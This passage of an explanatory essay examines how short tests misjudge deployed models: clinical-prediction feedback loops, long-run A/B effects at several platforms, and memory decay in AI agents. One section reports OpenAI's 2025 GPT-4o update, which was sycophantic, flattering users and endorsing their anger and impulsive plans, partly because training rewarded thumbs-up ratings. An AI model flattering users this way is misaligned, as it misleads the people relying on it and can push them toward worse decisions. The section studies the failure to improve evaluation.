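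Both studies may be right. The Polish doctors were still using the software on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect fades once the software is gone, which would fit a change of habit better than a loss of skill. Doctors at a hospital that keeps the software permanently would still have the habit, and it would make their work worse when the software failed.

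### When acting on a prediction changes the outcome

Operators also affect the data a hospital uses to judge its model. Suppose the earlier table of 2,000 patients shows what happens when nobody acts on the alerts. The incumbent model gives 100 patients a 30% risk, and 30 of them deteriorate. If nurses visit all 100 and prevent 20 of those deteriorations, only 10% of the group deteriorate, a third of the predicted rate, and the model's AUROC falls from 0.76 to 0.70. The model appears worse by both measures, even though its alerts helped prevent 20 deteriorations. If the nurses later tire of the alerts and ignore them, the AUROC returns to 0.76, so a hospital that tracked only predictive accuracy would record alert fatigue as an improvement.

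In *Prognostic models will be victims of their own success, unless…*, Lenert, Matheny and Walsh (2019) argue that the more effective a model and the treatment it prompts are, the faster the model will appear to degrade. This can make real data hard to interpret. Vanderbilt's readmission model was stable for two and a half years, then may have begun to predict more readmissions than occurred. Davis and colleagues note that this could mean either better care or worse calibration.

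Withholding treatment because of a model's predictions can make a harmful model look good. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) gives the hypothetical example of a cancer centre that wants to give less radiotherapy. The centre builds a model that correctly predicts shorter survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, and it treats only the patients with the best predicted survival. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre treats the wrong patients.

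A hypothetical example shows the effect on accuracy. Before the model is deployed, all patients get radiotherapy, and 60 of 100 with slow-growing tumours survive six months, compared with 40 of 100 with fast-growing ones. Radiotherapy does not help the slow-growing group, so 60 still survive under the new policy. The fast-growing group no longer gets it, and only 20 survive. The policy causes 20 more deaths within six months, yet the model's AUROC rises from 0.60 to 0.71 because the two groups' outcomes are now further apart.

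Retraining can make such an error permanent. Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, imagine a model that gives a certain kind of patient a 9% chance of survival, just below the 10% that a hospital requires before it offers an artificial lung. These patients die without the machine, and the next version of the model, trained on these deaths, gives similar patients no chance of survival. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) gives a similar example from lending, in which a model rates a borrower as risky, the lender charges a higher interest rate, and the borrower defaults because of the extra cost.

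Good calibration does not show that a model is helping patients. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model is well calibrated both before and after a hospital starts to base treatment on it, the model has not improved anyone's outcome. If a change in treatment had affected some patients' outcomes, their risk would have changed, and the old predictions would no longer match it. The proof assumes that the mix of patients stays the same and that the hospital previously treated everybody or nobody. The second assumption fails in the hospital example, where nurses already act on the incumbent model's alerts. Drift also changes calibration, so worse calibration does not prove that the model has helped.

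### Candidates trained on the incumbent's successes

A vendor often retrains a model on records from a period when staff were acting on the previous version's alerts. In the hospital's records, only 10% of the high-risk group now deteriorates, because nurses visit those patients. The retrained candidate model therefore estimates their risk at 10%, below the 20% threshold for an alert.

In the first fortnight of the test, nurses still follow the incumbent's alerts. The candidate's predictions for this group are exactly right and the incumbent appears to overestimate the risk threefold, so the comparison favours the candidate. In the second fortnight, the candidate raises no alerts for these patients, and 15 of 50 deteriorate instead of five. A short test can miss this regression because total deteriorations rise only from 40 to 50, an increase that chance could easily produce. Even the rise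 from five to 15 may not appear if nurses remember what kind of patient the old alert flagged and keep visiting such patients for a few weeks.

Vaid and colleagues simulated such effects with data from 130,000 intensive-care admissions at Mount Sinai in New York and Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston. A model that predicted deaths lost between 9% and 39% of its specificity after one retraining, according to ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023). Specificity is the share of patients without the outcome whom a model leaves unflagged. It may fall for the reason seen in the hospital example, where the candidate now gives 10% to both the high-risk and the medium-risk group, so staff can't flag the 100 high-risk patients again without also flagging 400 others.

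Another department's model can also degrade a model's performance. In a second simulated scenario, a hospital already using a model to predict kidney injury built a new one to predict deaths, and the new model lost 8% to 15% of its specificity. Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?* explains that preventing one complication can also prevent the death that would have followed, so the records no longer show the usual link between the two. When a simulated hospital introduced both models at once, each reduced the other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28%. The size of these losses depends on how often doctors act on the predictions and how well the treatment works.

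### People who learn what a system rewards

People may also deliberately change their behaviour in response to a system that scores them. Spammers, for example, misspell words and change their wording to get past email filters, so a filter that works well in its first month may not work well in its twelfth. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of research on predictions that change what they predict, gives the example of borrowers who alter their finances to get a better credit score. It describes this as a possibility, not a documented case.

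Such adaptation can make a short test overstate the candidate's performance. Suppose a lender's incumbent model originally turned away 60 of every 100 applicants who would default, but now turns away 40 because applicants have learned to game it. The candidate relies on different information that nobody has learned to game, so it turns away 55 in a 28-day test. A year later, applicants have learned to game the candidate too, and it turns away 35. Customers who are not trying to game the system can also take months to respond to a changed product.

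The candidate isn't clearly a regression in this example, because applicants would probably stop gaming the incumbent once it was out of use. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* uses D(θ) for the distribution of data that appears after someone deploys a model with parameters θ. In this notation, the lender should compare the candidate on D(candidate) with the incumbent on D(incumbent). When both versions score the same applicants, as in a typical test, at least one of them is scoring people who have adapted to the other. "The same conditions" in the definition of a regression therefore has to mean the same outside circumstances, with people free to respond to each version.

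### When a short test understates the candidate

Staff can also get better at using a new tool. Suppose a new model flags 40 patients a month who need help and the current model flags 30. Nurses at first answer only 60% of the new model's unfamiliar alerts, compared with 90% of the current model's. They reach 24 patients with the new model and 27 with the current one, so the hospital rejects the new model. With practice, the nurses would have answered 90% of its alerts too and reached 36 patients.

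In a trial by Goh and colleagues, which Sánchez summarises, fifty physicians worked through written cases, some with access to GPT-4, a language model released in 2023, and some without. The median score was 76% with access and 74% without, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%, so the physicians had plenty of room to learn to use it better. Goh and colleagues suggest that physicians wrote poor prompts or dismissed correct suggestions. The trial did not test either explanation, but if they are right, a short test measured the physicians' inexperience more than the tool's value.

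Colonoscopy also provides long-term evidence of learning. Pedersen and colleagues describe a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which doctors' detection rates without the software did not decline after it was introduced, and doctors who were already good at finding adenomas improved faster. An editorial on that study, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls it a reassuring signal. Over three years, though, doctors may improve for reasons unrelated to the software.

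### Telling the explanations apart

The hospital cannot identify the cause from accuracy alone, since accuracy may fall because the model has got worse or because nurses have got better at preventing harm. It could distinguish between the main possibilities by also measuring how often alerts lead to visits and how patients fare compared with those on similar wards that still use the old model.

| What has happened | Alerts that lead to a visit | Apparent accuracy | Outcomes compared with wards on the incumbent |
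|---|---|---|---|
| The model has got worse | No change | Falls | Worse |
| Nurses have stopped answering alerts | Fall | Rises | Worse |
| Nurses have become better at preventing deterioration | No change or rise | Falls | Better |

The first of these measurements is easy, because the hospital can log visits. Balcarcel and colleagues recommend measuring how consistently clinicians follow a model's recommendations, because if clinicians follow them closely and the model seems to be getting less accurate, the model may be succeeding. However, the log would not show how well the nurses treated each patient.

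Comparing outcomes is harder. Van Amsterdam and colleagues consider the best test to be a cluster-randomised trial, which randomly assigns caregivers to work with or without the model. Randomising whole wards also avoids the problem in the Polish study, as long as nurses don't move between wards. But such trials are expensive and can take years, by which time the model may be out of date. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) proposes a narrower intervention test, which checks only whether predictions affect the outcomes they predict.

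Reviewers' attention is much easier to measure. The screening service could mix scans of known disease that the software misses into the reviewers' ordinary work. By the earlier formula, about 29 such scans in each period would be enough to detect a fall in the catch rate from 90% to 60%. To find out whether a fall reflects lost skill or only a habit of relying on the software, the service could have some reviewers work without the software for several weeks and see whether their catch rate recovers.

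## Short experiments and long-run effects

A company that runs a website or an app can easily assign people at random to the old or the new version and keep both running, which a hospital can rarely do. In the simplest randomised online experiment, or *A/B test*, half of the users in the test get the incumbent and half get the candidate. A holiday or a competitor's sale affects both halves alike, so apart from chance, any difference between them comes from the candidate. While it runs, the test measures how much better or worse the candidate performs than the incumbent under the same conditions, which most of the drift studies above could not do.

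*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. Platforms with more than 10 million monthly users run between 10,000 and over 100,000 experiments a year, typically for between three days and three months each. The paper also cites a survey of 13 organisations in which most experiments lasted two weeks or less. A change that passes such a test may stay in place for years, so platforms have to judge its effect a year later from its effect on day 14.

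### Why an effect changes with time

Users may click on something because it is new or confusing, and then stop. This *novelty effect* makes the early result too large. In a *primacy effect*, people who are used to the old version are slow to take up the new one, so its effect starts small and grows as they adopt it. *User learning* is the general term for changes in behaviour that come from experience with a version.

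*Novelty and Primacy* (Sadeghi, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) describes a test on Microsoft's news page, msn.com, that replaced a button opening the Outlook.com website with one opening the Mail app. Clicks rose by 28% on the button, 27% on the button next to it, and 4.7% on the whole page. A team that measured success by clicks would have judged the change an improvement, but the extra clicks on the button fell rapidly from day to day. The researchers think that people clicked expecting their usual webmail, tried the neighbouring button to see if that was broken too, and eventually gave up. Microsoft stopped the test early to avoid annoying users. In this case, a team could have spotted the problem within a short window by looking at each day separately.

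A fading effect can also make a harmless change look bad. In another Microsoft test, with about 300,000 users in each group, an application showed users a special page after an update to explain what had changed. Views of the regular page fell by 5.1% in the first three days. In the third week the difference was 1.2%, which could easily be chance.

An effect can change for reasons other than learning. Sigerson and colleagues also list seasons, purchases that customers merely make earlier than they would have, and a platform running out of its best material.

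### How Google measured learning

Running a test for longer does not by itself show how much users have learned. Suppose a search engine shows extra ads to one group for six months. If advertisers bid more in December, the immediate effect of the extra ads changes in December too, whatever users have learned by then. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015), in *Focusing on the Long-term*, faced this problem at Google. They wanted to measure *ads blindness*, users' growing tendency to ignore ads, and its opposite, *ads sightedness*. In a blog post on the method, *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, they write that they found it basically impossible to correct for changes in the immediate effect by modelling. They changed the design of the experiment instead:

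1. Both groups first get the same version, as a check that the random assignment worked.
2. One group then gets the candidate for a long period, often about three months, while the other stays on the incumbent.
3. Afterward both groups get the same version again. The candidate now has no immediate effect, so any remaining difference in behaviour comes from what people learned earlier.
4. Because step 3 gives no results until the treatment is over, Google adds a third group during step 2. Every day it draws new users at random from a large pool that otherwise sees the incumbent, and shows them the candidate for that day only. These fresh users and the long-exposed users see the same thing on the same day, so the difference between them is the learning so far.

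In ten tests of different ad loads and ranking methods, the learned effect approached a stable level along a curve of roughly this form:

L(t) = L∞ × (1 − e^(−kt))

L(t) is the learned effect after t days, L∞ is the level at which it settles, and k is the speed of learning. One value of k fitted all ten tests reasonably well.

In an invented example, users click on 80 ads per 1,000 searches with the incumbent. A candidate that shows more ads gets 92 clicks per 1,000 searches from fresh users, an immediate gain of 12.

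| Clicks per 1,000 searches | Day 30 | Day 60 | Day 90 | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incumbent | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Candidate, fresh users | 92 | 92 | 92 | 92 |
| Candidate, long-exposed users | 84 | 80 | 78 | 76 |
| Learned effect | −8 | −12 | −14 | −16 |

The candidate is four clicks ahead on day 30 but ends up four behind. A team could have predicted this from just the first two months of data. Learning reduced clicks by eight in the first month and by another four in the second, so if it follows an exponential curve, it will reduce them by two more in the third, one more in the fourth, and 16 in total. Real data would be much noisier, so it helps to know k from earlier tests.

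Google's design needs a great many users and identifies them by *cookies*, small files in the browser that people can delete. Sadeghi and colleagues propose an estimate that needs no additional groups. They take the change over time in the candidate group and subtract the change over the same time in the incumbent group. In a simulated 14-day test with a true learning speed of 0.33 a day, this estimate averaged 0.34. A version of the Google design, which had to divide the same users among 14 groups, averaged 0.58 with a standard error of 2.1, so it was nearly useless at that size. However, their method would count a seasonal change in the immediate effect as learning, and the simulation contained no such change.

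Google used its results to decide how many ads to show on its mobile search pages, and over two years it cut the number by about half. In the blog post, Hohnhold and colleagues describe the effect on users and the business as positive. They add that short A/B tests might support the idea that more ads bring in more money, but that this idea is misguided in the long run.

### Pandora's 21-month test

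Few published tests have run as long, with as many people, as one at Pandora, an American music-streaming service whose free version plays audio ads. In *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising*, Goli, Huang and colleagues (2024) followed almost 35 million listeners from June 2014 to April 2016. Nine groups, each with 1% of listeners, got different numbers of ad breaks and ads per break, and another 10% kept the usual schedule. The average load ranged from 2.7 ads an hour in the lowest group to 5.0 in the highest, because Pandora could not always find an advertiser for a slot and the experiment covered only its mobile app.

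A 1% increase in ads reduced listening time by about 0.02% at the start of the experiment and 0.07% by the end. The effect kept growing until it levelled off after 12 to 15 months, so a test of a month or two could have underestimated it by a factor of three. About 82% of the lost listening came from people who listened on fewer days or stopped altogether, and only 18% from people listening for less time on the days they tuned in. This may be why the full effect took so long to appear, since people annoyed by ads usually leave at different times.

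The longer test might not have changed Pandora's decision. One more ad an hour is about 28% more than the usual load, and it reduced listening by 2.1% in the final month. Pandora would still have played about 25% more ads in total, compared with 27% by the first month's estimate. An effect can therefore triple and still be too small to reverse a decision, although this simple calculation ignores the price of each ad and the extra listeners who bought the ad-free version.

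Sigerson and colleagues report that badges on Pinterest, a site for saving and sharing images, raised the number of daily users by 7% at first. Badges are small marks that show users there is something new to see. In a test that ran for more than a year, the gain fell to 2.5%. Anyone who had budgeted for 7% would have overestimated the lasting gain, but keeping the badges was still correct if the aim was more daily users.

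### Reversals at Facebook and YouTube

In a few cases, the long-run effect had the opposite sign to the short-run effect. Social platforms mostly rank posts by *predicted engagement*, the estimated chance that a user will click, comment or watch, and then adjust the ranking for quality. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) describes a random group of Facebook users whose feeds used fewer quality signals. The largest effect came from switching off the signals against clickbait and against pages that exist mainly to show ads. After one month, these users were more active than other users by most measures and saw about 0.4% more posts. After two years, they were less active. If Facebook had been considering this feed for launch, it would have passed a one-month test and later turned out to be a regression.

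YouTube made the opposite kind of change by pushing trashy, sensational videos further down its rankings. Cunningham and colleagues report that people were watching 0.5% less three weeks later. By three months, watch time had recovered and was higher than in a group without the change. A three-week test would therefore have led YouTube to reject a good change. Facebook saw a similar pattern when it sent only relevant notifications. Time spent on the site fell at first, but after a year it was higher than in the comparison group.

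| Change | Early effect | Later effect |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer quality signals (Facebook) | About 0.4% more posts seen after one month | Lower activity after two years |
| Low-quality videos ranked lower (YouTube) | 0.5% less watch time after three weeks | More watch time after three months |
| 1% more ads (Pandora) | 0.02% less listening | 0.07% less listening after 21 months |
| Badges (Pinterest) | 7% more daily users | 2.5% more daily users |

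A plausible explanation for both reversals is that clickbait gets clicks today but disappoints people, who then come back a little less often. But the evidence for these reversals is weaker than for Pandora's. Cunningham and colleagues don't give the size of either later effect, and both results became public indirectly, Facebook's two-year result through a book and YouTube's through a quotation from someone at the company. Facebook also kept changing its feed during those two years, so the two groups may have differed in more ways at the end than at the beginning.

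### Two hundred tests at Netflix

The best published count of how often short tests mislead comes from Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests*. They checked whether the first 14 days of 200 Netflix tests of personalisation algorithms, with 1,098 candidate versions, would have led to the same conclusions as the full 63 days. They used each user's first 14 days of data to predict that user's 63-day average, then compared the predictions for the candidate and the incumbent. The conclusions (significantly better, significantly worse, or no significant difference) matched those from the full 63 days in about 95% of cases.

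That figure should be compared with a baseline. About 79% of the 63-day results showed no significant difference, so always predicting "no difference" would have matched 79% of them without any data. The 63-day average also includes the first 14 days, which make up 22% of it, so the overlap alone produces some agreement.

Of every 100 candidates that the 63-day results would have launched, the two-week rule would have launched 65. It would also have launched about 17 others whose 63-day results were not clearly positive, but none that were significantly worse at 63 days. So most of its mistakes were the safer kind, in which it passed over good candidates.

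Zhang and colleagues argue that shorter tests are worthwhile even though they miss some good candidates. Netflix would need about 53% more tests to make up for the missed candidates, and shortening tests from two months to two weeks could make room for up to four times as many. The argument assumes that the company has many more ideas of similar quality and that tests take few resources. A hospital that gets one new version from its vendor every few years doesn't have other candidates waiting to be tested, and a mistaken launch there does more harm than one at Netflix.

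Most participants in Sigerson and colleagues' workshop took a similar view. They did not consider sign reversals a common problem, and they thought that published work exaggerates them because a reversal makes a better story. They named three exceptions: changes to quality or relevance signals, aggressive selling in games, and some pricing experiments. Sigerson and colleagues also cite Microsoft researchers who, as of 2012, could not find an experiment in which a significant result had become significant in the opposite direction.

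### How far does this evidence reach?

That evidence supports conclusions with some confidence out to about two months. Pandora's ad effect was still growing after a year, and its results at two weeks and two months would have agreed even though both were far too small. The workshop's participants said that when a social platform changes its ranking, the effect on daily users takes around a month to reach half its final size. If such an effect follows the exponential curve above, with a half-life of 30 days, it has reached 28% of its final size on day 14 and 77% on day 63. The sign is right on both days. But by the sample-size formula used earlier, detecting the effect on day 14 takes about 13 times as many users as detecting the complete effect, so short experiments will miss many slow effects.

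Few experiments run long enough to measure long-run effects. Large platforms run tens of thousands of tests every year, and the workshop counted at least seven platforms that run some tests of a single feature for three months or more. These long tests aren't a random sample, because teams usually stop a test early if the effect is very large in either direction, and reserve long comparisons for their most important changes.

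This selection could hide reversals of both kinds. If a candidate looks bad after two weeks, the team drops it, and nobody learns whether it would have recovered, as YouTube's did. If it looks good, the team gives it to everybody and usually keeps no holdback, so nobody can see whether it later falls behind. Publication has the opposite effect, for the reason the participants gave. The experts' judgment still deserves weight, because they have seen many results that their employers never published. Sigerson and colleagues say that systematic public evidence on how effects change over time is scarce. The claim that reversals are rare over the first two months, with known exceptions, seems well supported, but there isn't enough evidence to estimate the rate over three years.

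Of the three exceptions, changes to quality or relevance signals matter most for learning systems, because they happen whenever a team retrains a recommender or alters what it optimises.

### Predicting the long run from short-term measures

A company that can't wait a year for a result can try to predict it. A *surrogate index* is a prediction of a long-run outcome from several short-term measures. Suppose a streaming service wants to know whether a candidate recommender will keep people subscribed for six months, but has only two weeks of data. In its old records, each additional hour someone watched in a two-week period was associated with a two-percentage-point higher chance of still subscribing six months later. If the candidate raises viewing by half an hour over the two weeks, the index predicts a gain of one percentage point. A real index would use more measures than viewing time,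 but the calculation is the same.

The prediction is sound only if two assumptions hold. The first, *surrogacy*, is that the recommender affects whether people stay only through the short-term measures, so people who watch the same amount are equally likely to stay whichever recommender they had. Suppose the candidate adds its half hour of viewing by starting the next episode automatically, and this annoys people enough to make them three points more likely to leave than others who watch just as much. The candidate then lowers retention by two points instead of raising it by the predicted one.

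The second assumption, *comparability*, is that the relation in the old records still holds. If a cheaper rival has since appeared and an hour of viewing is now worth only half a point, the true gain is a quarter of a point. The relation also has to be causal. People with a lot of free time both watch more and stay longer, but a better recommender does not give busy people more free time. Treating such a relation as causal can produce an estimate with the wrong sign. Goli and colleagues found that ordinary statistical methods, applied to Pandora listeners' records without using the random assignment, implied that more ads would reduce paid subscriptions. In the experiment, more ads increased them.

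Surrogacy is especially doubtful for a permanent change, because the candidate goes on affecting people after the short window closes. Hartog, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Many Hands Make Light Work*, examined 196 past experiments at DoorDash, a food-delivery company. If surrogacy held, the difference between the two groups should have followed the same trend over time as the outcome. In the DoorDash data, the outcomes fluctuated much more than the differences did. They propose learning from whole experiments instead of individual users. To predict a new candidate's effect on day 55 from its first 20 days, they find the past experiments with the most similar early effects and look at how those turned out. This avoids the surrogacy assumption, but it requires a large stock of finished long tests, which few companies have. It also assumes that the new candidate is the same kind of change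 as the old ones.

Google also had few data points. Hohnhold and colleagues built a model that predicts ads blindness from the quality of the ads people see, and each data point was a study that usually took about three months.

Netflix can observe who stays subscribed by the end of a test, but most changes affect retention too little for an ordinary test to detect. Chou (2026), in *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star*, proposes a weighted average of the effect on the real outcome and the effect on a more sensitive short-term measure. The weight on the real outcome increases with the size of the test, and in an unlimited test the real outcome would get all the weight.

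A surrogate can also fail because people start to aim at it, as Sigerson and colleagues describe. A team notices that in past tests, changes that made people more active on day 7 also made them more active on day 60. It then sends every user a notification every seven days. Activity on day 7 goes up, but nothing has changed that would bring anyone back on day 60. Day 7 activity used to predict day 60 activity because it reflected interest in the product, and the notification raises activity without raising interest. A machine learning system can do the same without the team intending it. A recommender that learns to maximise two-week viewing will use whatever raises it, including things that no past experiment tried. The index is therefore least reliable for candidates that score unusually well on it.

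### When the measure is the problem

Running a test for longer does not fix an unsuitable measure. Since 2013 Facebook has kept a random 0.5% of its users almost free of ads. *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2024) compared them with ordinary users after nine years. Users with ads spent 9.4% less time on Facebook. The researchers also offered 53,166 users money to give up Facebook for a month, with a small chance that the offer would be carried out. The median amount users required was $31.95 without ads and $31.04 with them, a difference well within chance. Even after nine years, time spent suggests that ads make Facebook worse for users, while the value users place on it shows no clear difference.

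OpenAI's update of GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, is often presented as a case study in short-term testing. The company finished releasing the update on Friday, April 25, 2025. The new version was *sycophantic*. It flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. By Sunday OpenAI had noticed a problem, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

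The update had passed its tests, which OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists as automated evaluations, hands-on sessions with expert testers, safety checks, and an A/B test with a small number of users. The A/B test measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, and the users seemed to like the new model. No evaluation in the release process measured sycophancy. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI decided to go with the users' ratings.

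OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the problem to focusing too much on short-term feedback and not fully accounting for how people's interactions with ChatGPT evolve. The company's longer analysis, published on May 2, attributes more of the problem to the measures. The dates support this, because the fault became obvious within two days of full release and so did not need a long window to detect. Running the same A/B test for more weeks would have brought in more thumbs-up ratings from people who enjoyed being agreed with, at least until they tired of it.

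The ratings were also a poor check on this update because OpenAI had used thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as an additional reward in training, so the test partly measured what the training had optimized. The notification example had the same problem, except that a product team, rather than a model, was optimizing for the metric. OpenAI believes that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal that had been limiting sycophancy.

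A direct test could have been very short, such as giving both versions 200 bad business plans and counting how often each version praised them. If the old version praised 20% of the plans and the new one 40%, the formula used earlier gives a required sample of only about 80 plans per version. Full release let many more of ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users encounter the behaviour and object to it in writing, which is more informative than a thumbs-up or thumbs-down rating.

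A short evaluation window may still have hidden slower effects of the update. Users could tire of the flattery after a month, or come to depend on it and make worse decisions, and neither would show in a test of a few days. OpenAI still had the old version and preferred it, so it judged the update a regression. But the update was withdrawn within the week, so its long-run effect on users is unknown.

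Facebook's feed with fewer quality signals falls between this case and Pandora's. A count of the clickbait in people's feeds would have gone up on the first day, but Facebook needed two years of data to learn that the change also made people less active. Now that it has that result, Facebook can use the first-day count to judge the next candidate, until publishers learn to write clickbait that the classifier doesn't recognise.

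## Agents whose stored state changes

The hospital's alert keeps no memory, so two patients with the same inputs get the same risk estimate, whether they arrive on day 1 or day 1,000. An AI *agent*, a language model that carries out tasks over many steps, often keeps notes about its conversations. It summarises the notes when they grow too long, searches them when a new request comes in, and revises them when something changes. Its answers depend on these notes as well as on the model, so an agent can get worse while the model's weights (the numbers set in training) stay the same.

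Suppose the hospital gives its dialysis clinic an assistant that keeps notes on each patient. Patients come three times a week, so each patient's notes cover at most 12 visits on day 28 and about 156 after a year. Running the test at a hundred clinics would produce notes on thousands of patients, but none would cover more than 12 visits.

The Claude Code bug that deleted old reasoning after an idle hour also damaged an agent's stored state, though only within one session. An agent's memory can decay over many sessions even without a bug.

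### Four ways a memory can fail

Zhu, Ro and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agents Are Aging Too*, call this decline aging and divide it into four mechanisms. At the dialysis clinic, they might look like this:

- *Lost detail* (compression). A summary records that the patient is allergic to an antibiotic but drops its name.
- *Crowding* (interference). The patient's usual dose is still in the notes, but a search for it brings up the doses of a brother and a neighbour, whom the patient has also mentioned.
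- *Outdated facts* (revision). The patient has changed pharmacies twice, and the assistant sends the prescription to the first one.
- *Loss after maintenance*. The vendor installs a new model to write the summaries, and it deletes things the old one had kept.

Their benchmark, AgingBench, measures all four on computer-generated histories. A program inserts facts, such as the user's library membership number, into the first eight sessions of ordinary-looking conversations between a user and an assistant. Later sessions add similar facts that could be confused with these, such as an uncle's membership number. Some facts, such as where the user works, keep changing. The main runs last 50 sessions, or about 122,000 tokens, and others last 200 sessions.

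At ten checkpoints from session 8 to session 50, the researchers freeze the memory and ask questions. The program planted every fact, so the right answer at each checkpoint is known, and simple rules can score the replies without a second model as judge. The questions are answerable, since a strong model given the full history got 99% of them right and an audit flagged only 3.7% as flawed.

Zhu and colleagues tested ten memory systems of three types. Two are retrieval stores, which index the original conversations and search them. Five use a model to turn each conversation into short entries, then search those entries. The other three keep a text short enough to include in every prompt: a notebook that the model edits, a summary that it rewrites after every session ("Summarize"), and a copy of the latest session plus a summary of everything older ("Consolidating").

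### Eight sessions against fifty

The next table shows how often two of the newer models in the study answered questions about unchanging facts correctly, early and late.

| Memory | GPT-6 Luna, session 8 → 50 | Claude Haiku 5.5, session 8 → 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Full history, no memory system | 100% → 94% | 97% → 97% |
| Search of the raw text (Naive RAG) | 99% → 62% | 98% → 69% |
| Notebook | 90% → 87% | 97% → 92% |
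| Consolidating | 49% → 2% | 91% → 8% |

With GPT-6 Luna, raw-text search starts nine points ahead of the notebook and ends 25 points behind. If both scores changed at a steady rate, they would cross at about session 19. At the dialysis clinic that would be in the seventh week, so a 28-day test would favour raw-text search, even though it later does worse. The crossing is clearer than most in the drift studies, and both systems use the same model.

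The top row is relevant to long conversations because the model there reads everything said so far. Older and smaller models did badly at this. GPT-4o mini fell from 93% to 8% as the history grew, while Haiku 5.5 did not decline. For histories of this length, a team with a good enough model could avoid most of the problem by skipping the memory system, but the model would have to process the whole history for each answer. These questions test only recall, and AgingBench did not measure whether a model's safeguards also weaken in long conversations.

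### Different memories, different faults

The next table breaks down the losses with GPT-6 Luna. Lost detail is the share of facts no longer in memory at session 50. Crowding is the fall in accuracy since session 8 on facts still in memory. The last column shows the share of changed items for which the agent gave an old value.

| Memory | Lost detail | Crowding | Outdated facts |
|---|---|---|---|
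| Naive RAG (searches raw text) | 0% | 37 points | 54% |
| MemoryOS (searches entries) | 0% | 22 points | 85% |
| SimpleMem (searches entries) | 0% | 11 points | 9% |
| Notebook | 9% | 3 points | 6% |
| Summarize | 56% | 21 points | 13% |
| Consolidating | 97% | 17 points | 4% |

Systems that keep everything also keep every old value, and a search may return one of those instead of the current one. Systems that consolidate what they store follow recent changes well but lose almost everything the user mentioned only once. A clinic would therefore need to know whether it matters more to track details that change, such as a patient's pharmacy, or to retain lasting ones that may be mentioned only once, such as an allergy.

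Zhu and colleagues emphasise that no system had the smallest loss on all four mechanisms, but SimpleMem came close. With Haiku 5.5 it lost no facts, lost four points to crowding and lost 6% to outdated values, and replacing its model did no harm. Choosing a memory system may therefore involve less of a trade-off than the general finding suggests.

Some questions, such as how many times a fact has changed, require the fact's whole history. In a 200-session experiment, GPT-6 Luna with the full history in view answered that question correctly 92% of the time when there had been six versions and 6% of the time when there had been 30. It still named the current version in 83% of cases. A clinic that needs to know how many times a dose has changed would be safer using a database field that counts the changes than any of these memories.

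### Replacing the model behind the memory

In the maintenance test, one model builds the memory up to session 30, and then a second model takes over all later writing. In a parallel run on the same history, the first model continues writing, which provides a comparison that most drift studies lack. The first model answers the questions in both runs, so any difference in results comes from what the writer did to the memory.

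Each number below is the additional share of early facts, in percentage points, that the memory had lost by session 50 because of the swap. A negative number means the memory lost fewer early facts because of the swap.

| Memory | Haiku 4.5 replaced by 5.5 | Haiku 5.5 replaced by 4.5 | GPT-4o mini replaced by GPT-6 Luna | GPT-6 Luna replaced by GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notebook | −1 | 0 | −21 | 18 |
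| Summarize | 22 | −5 | −3 | 24 |
| Consolidating | 64 | −4 | 7 | −1 |
| The six others with a model that writes | 0 to 2 | 0 to 3 | −1 to 0 | 0 to 1 |

The largest loss followed an upgrade from Haiku 4.5 to Haiku 5.5. When the newer model took over a Consolidating memory that Haiku 4.5 had built, 64% of the early facts that would otherwise have survived disappeared. The reverse swap did no harm. Swaps in either direction barely affected the systems that search stored text or entries, because a new model adds to those stores without rewriting most of what is already there.

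When each model worked alone, Haiku 5.5 lost 1% of facts with a notebook, compared with 17% for Haiku 4.5, but 88% with a Consolidating memory, compared with 30%. Haiku 5.5 may have done poorly with the Consolidating memory because the software cuts off any summary that exceeds its word limit, so a model that writes longer summaries would lose more facts. After one model replaces another, the share of facts lost from a memory that rewrites itself tends to move toward what the new model would have lost working alone.

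The 64% figure rests on only 12 histories, and Zhu and colleagues report no measure of its spread. For the GPT models, the standard deviation across histories was as high as 50 points. If the Haiku results varied as much, the standard error would be about 14 points, and a loss of 64 points would still be very unlikely to occur by chance.

This is some of the best evidence for the third premise of the argument against short windows, that a change can hurt the candidate more than the incumbent. The problem is also easy to miss, because a team that tries out Haiku 5.5 with new users starts from empty memories, which have no old facts to lose. Going back to Haiku 4.5 later will not restore the deleted facts unless somebody saved a copy of the memory before the swap.

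### Locating the fault

A wrong answer may come from what the agent wrote down, what its search found, or how the model used what it was shown. Zhu and colleagues tell these apart by replacing one stage at a time with a perfect version:

1. The agent works as deployed.
2. It gets a perfect search of its own notes. Whatever it searches for, it receives the stored entries that contain the right answer or a rival, with nothing to mark which is which.
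3. It gets perfect notes as well, in the form of the relevant passages from the original conversations.

Suppose an agent answers 60% of questions correctly in the first condition, 85% in the second and 98% in the third. Then search accounts for 25 percentage points of the error, writing for 13, and the model's use of the material for the remaining 2.

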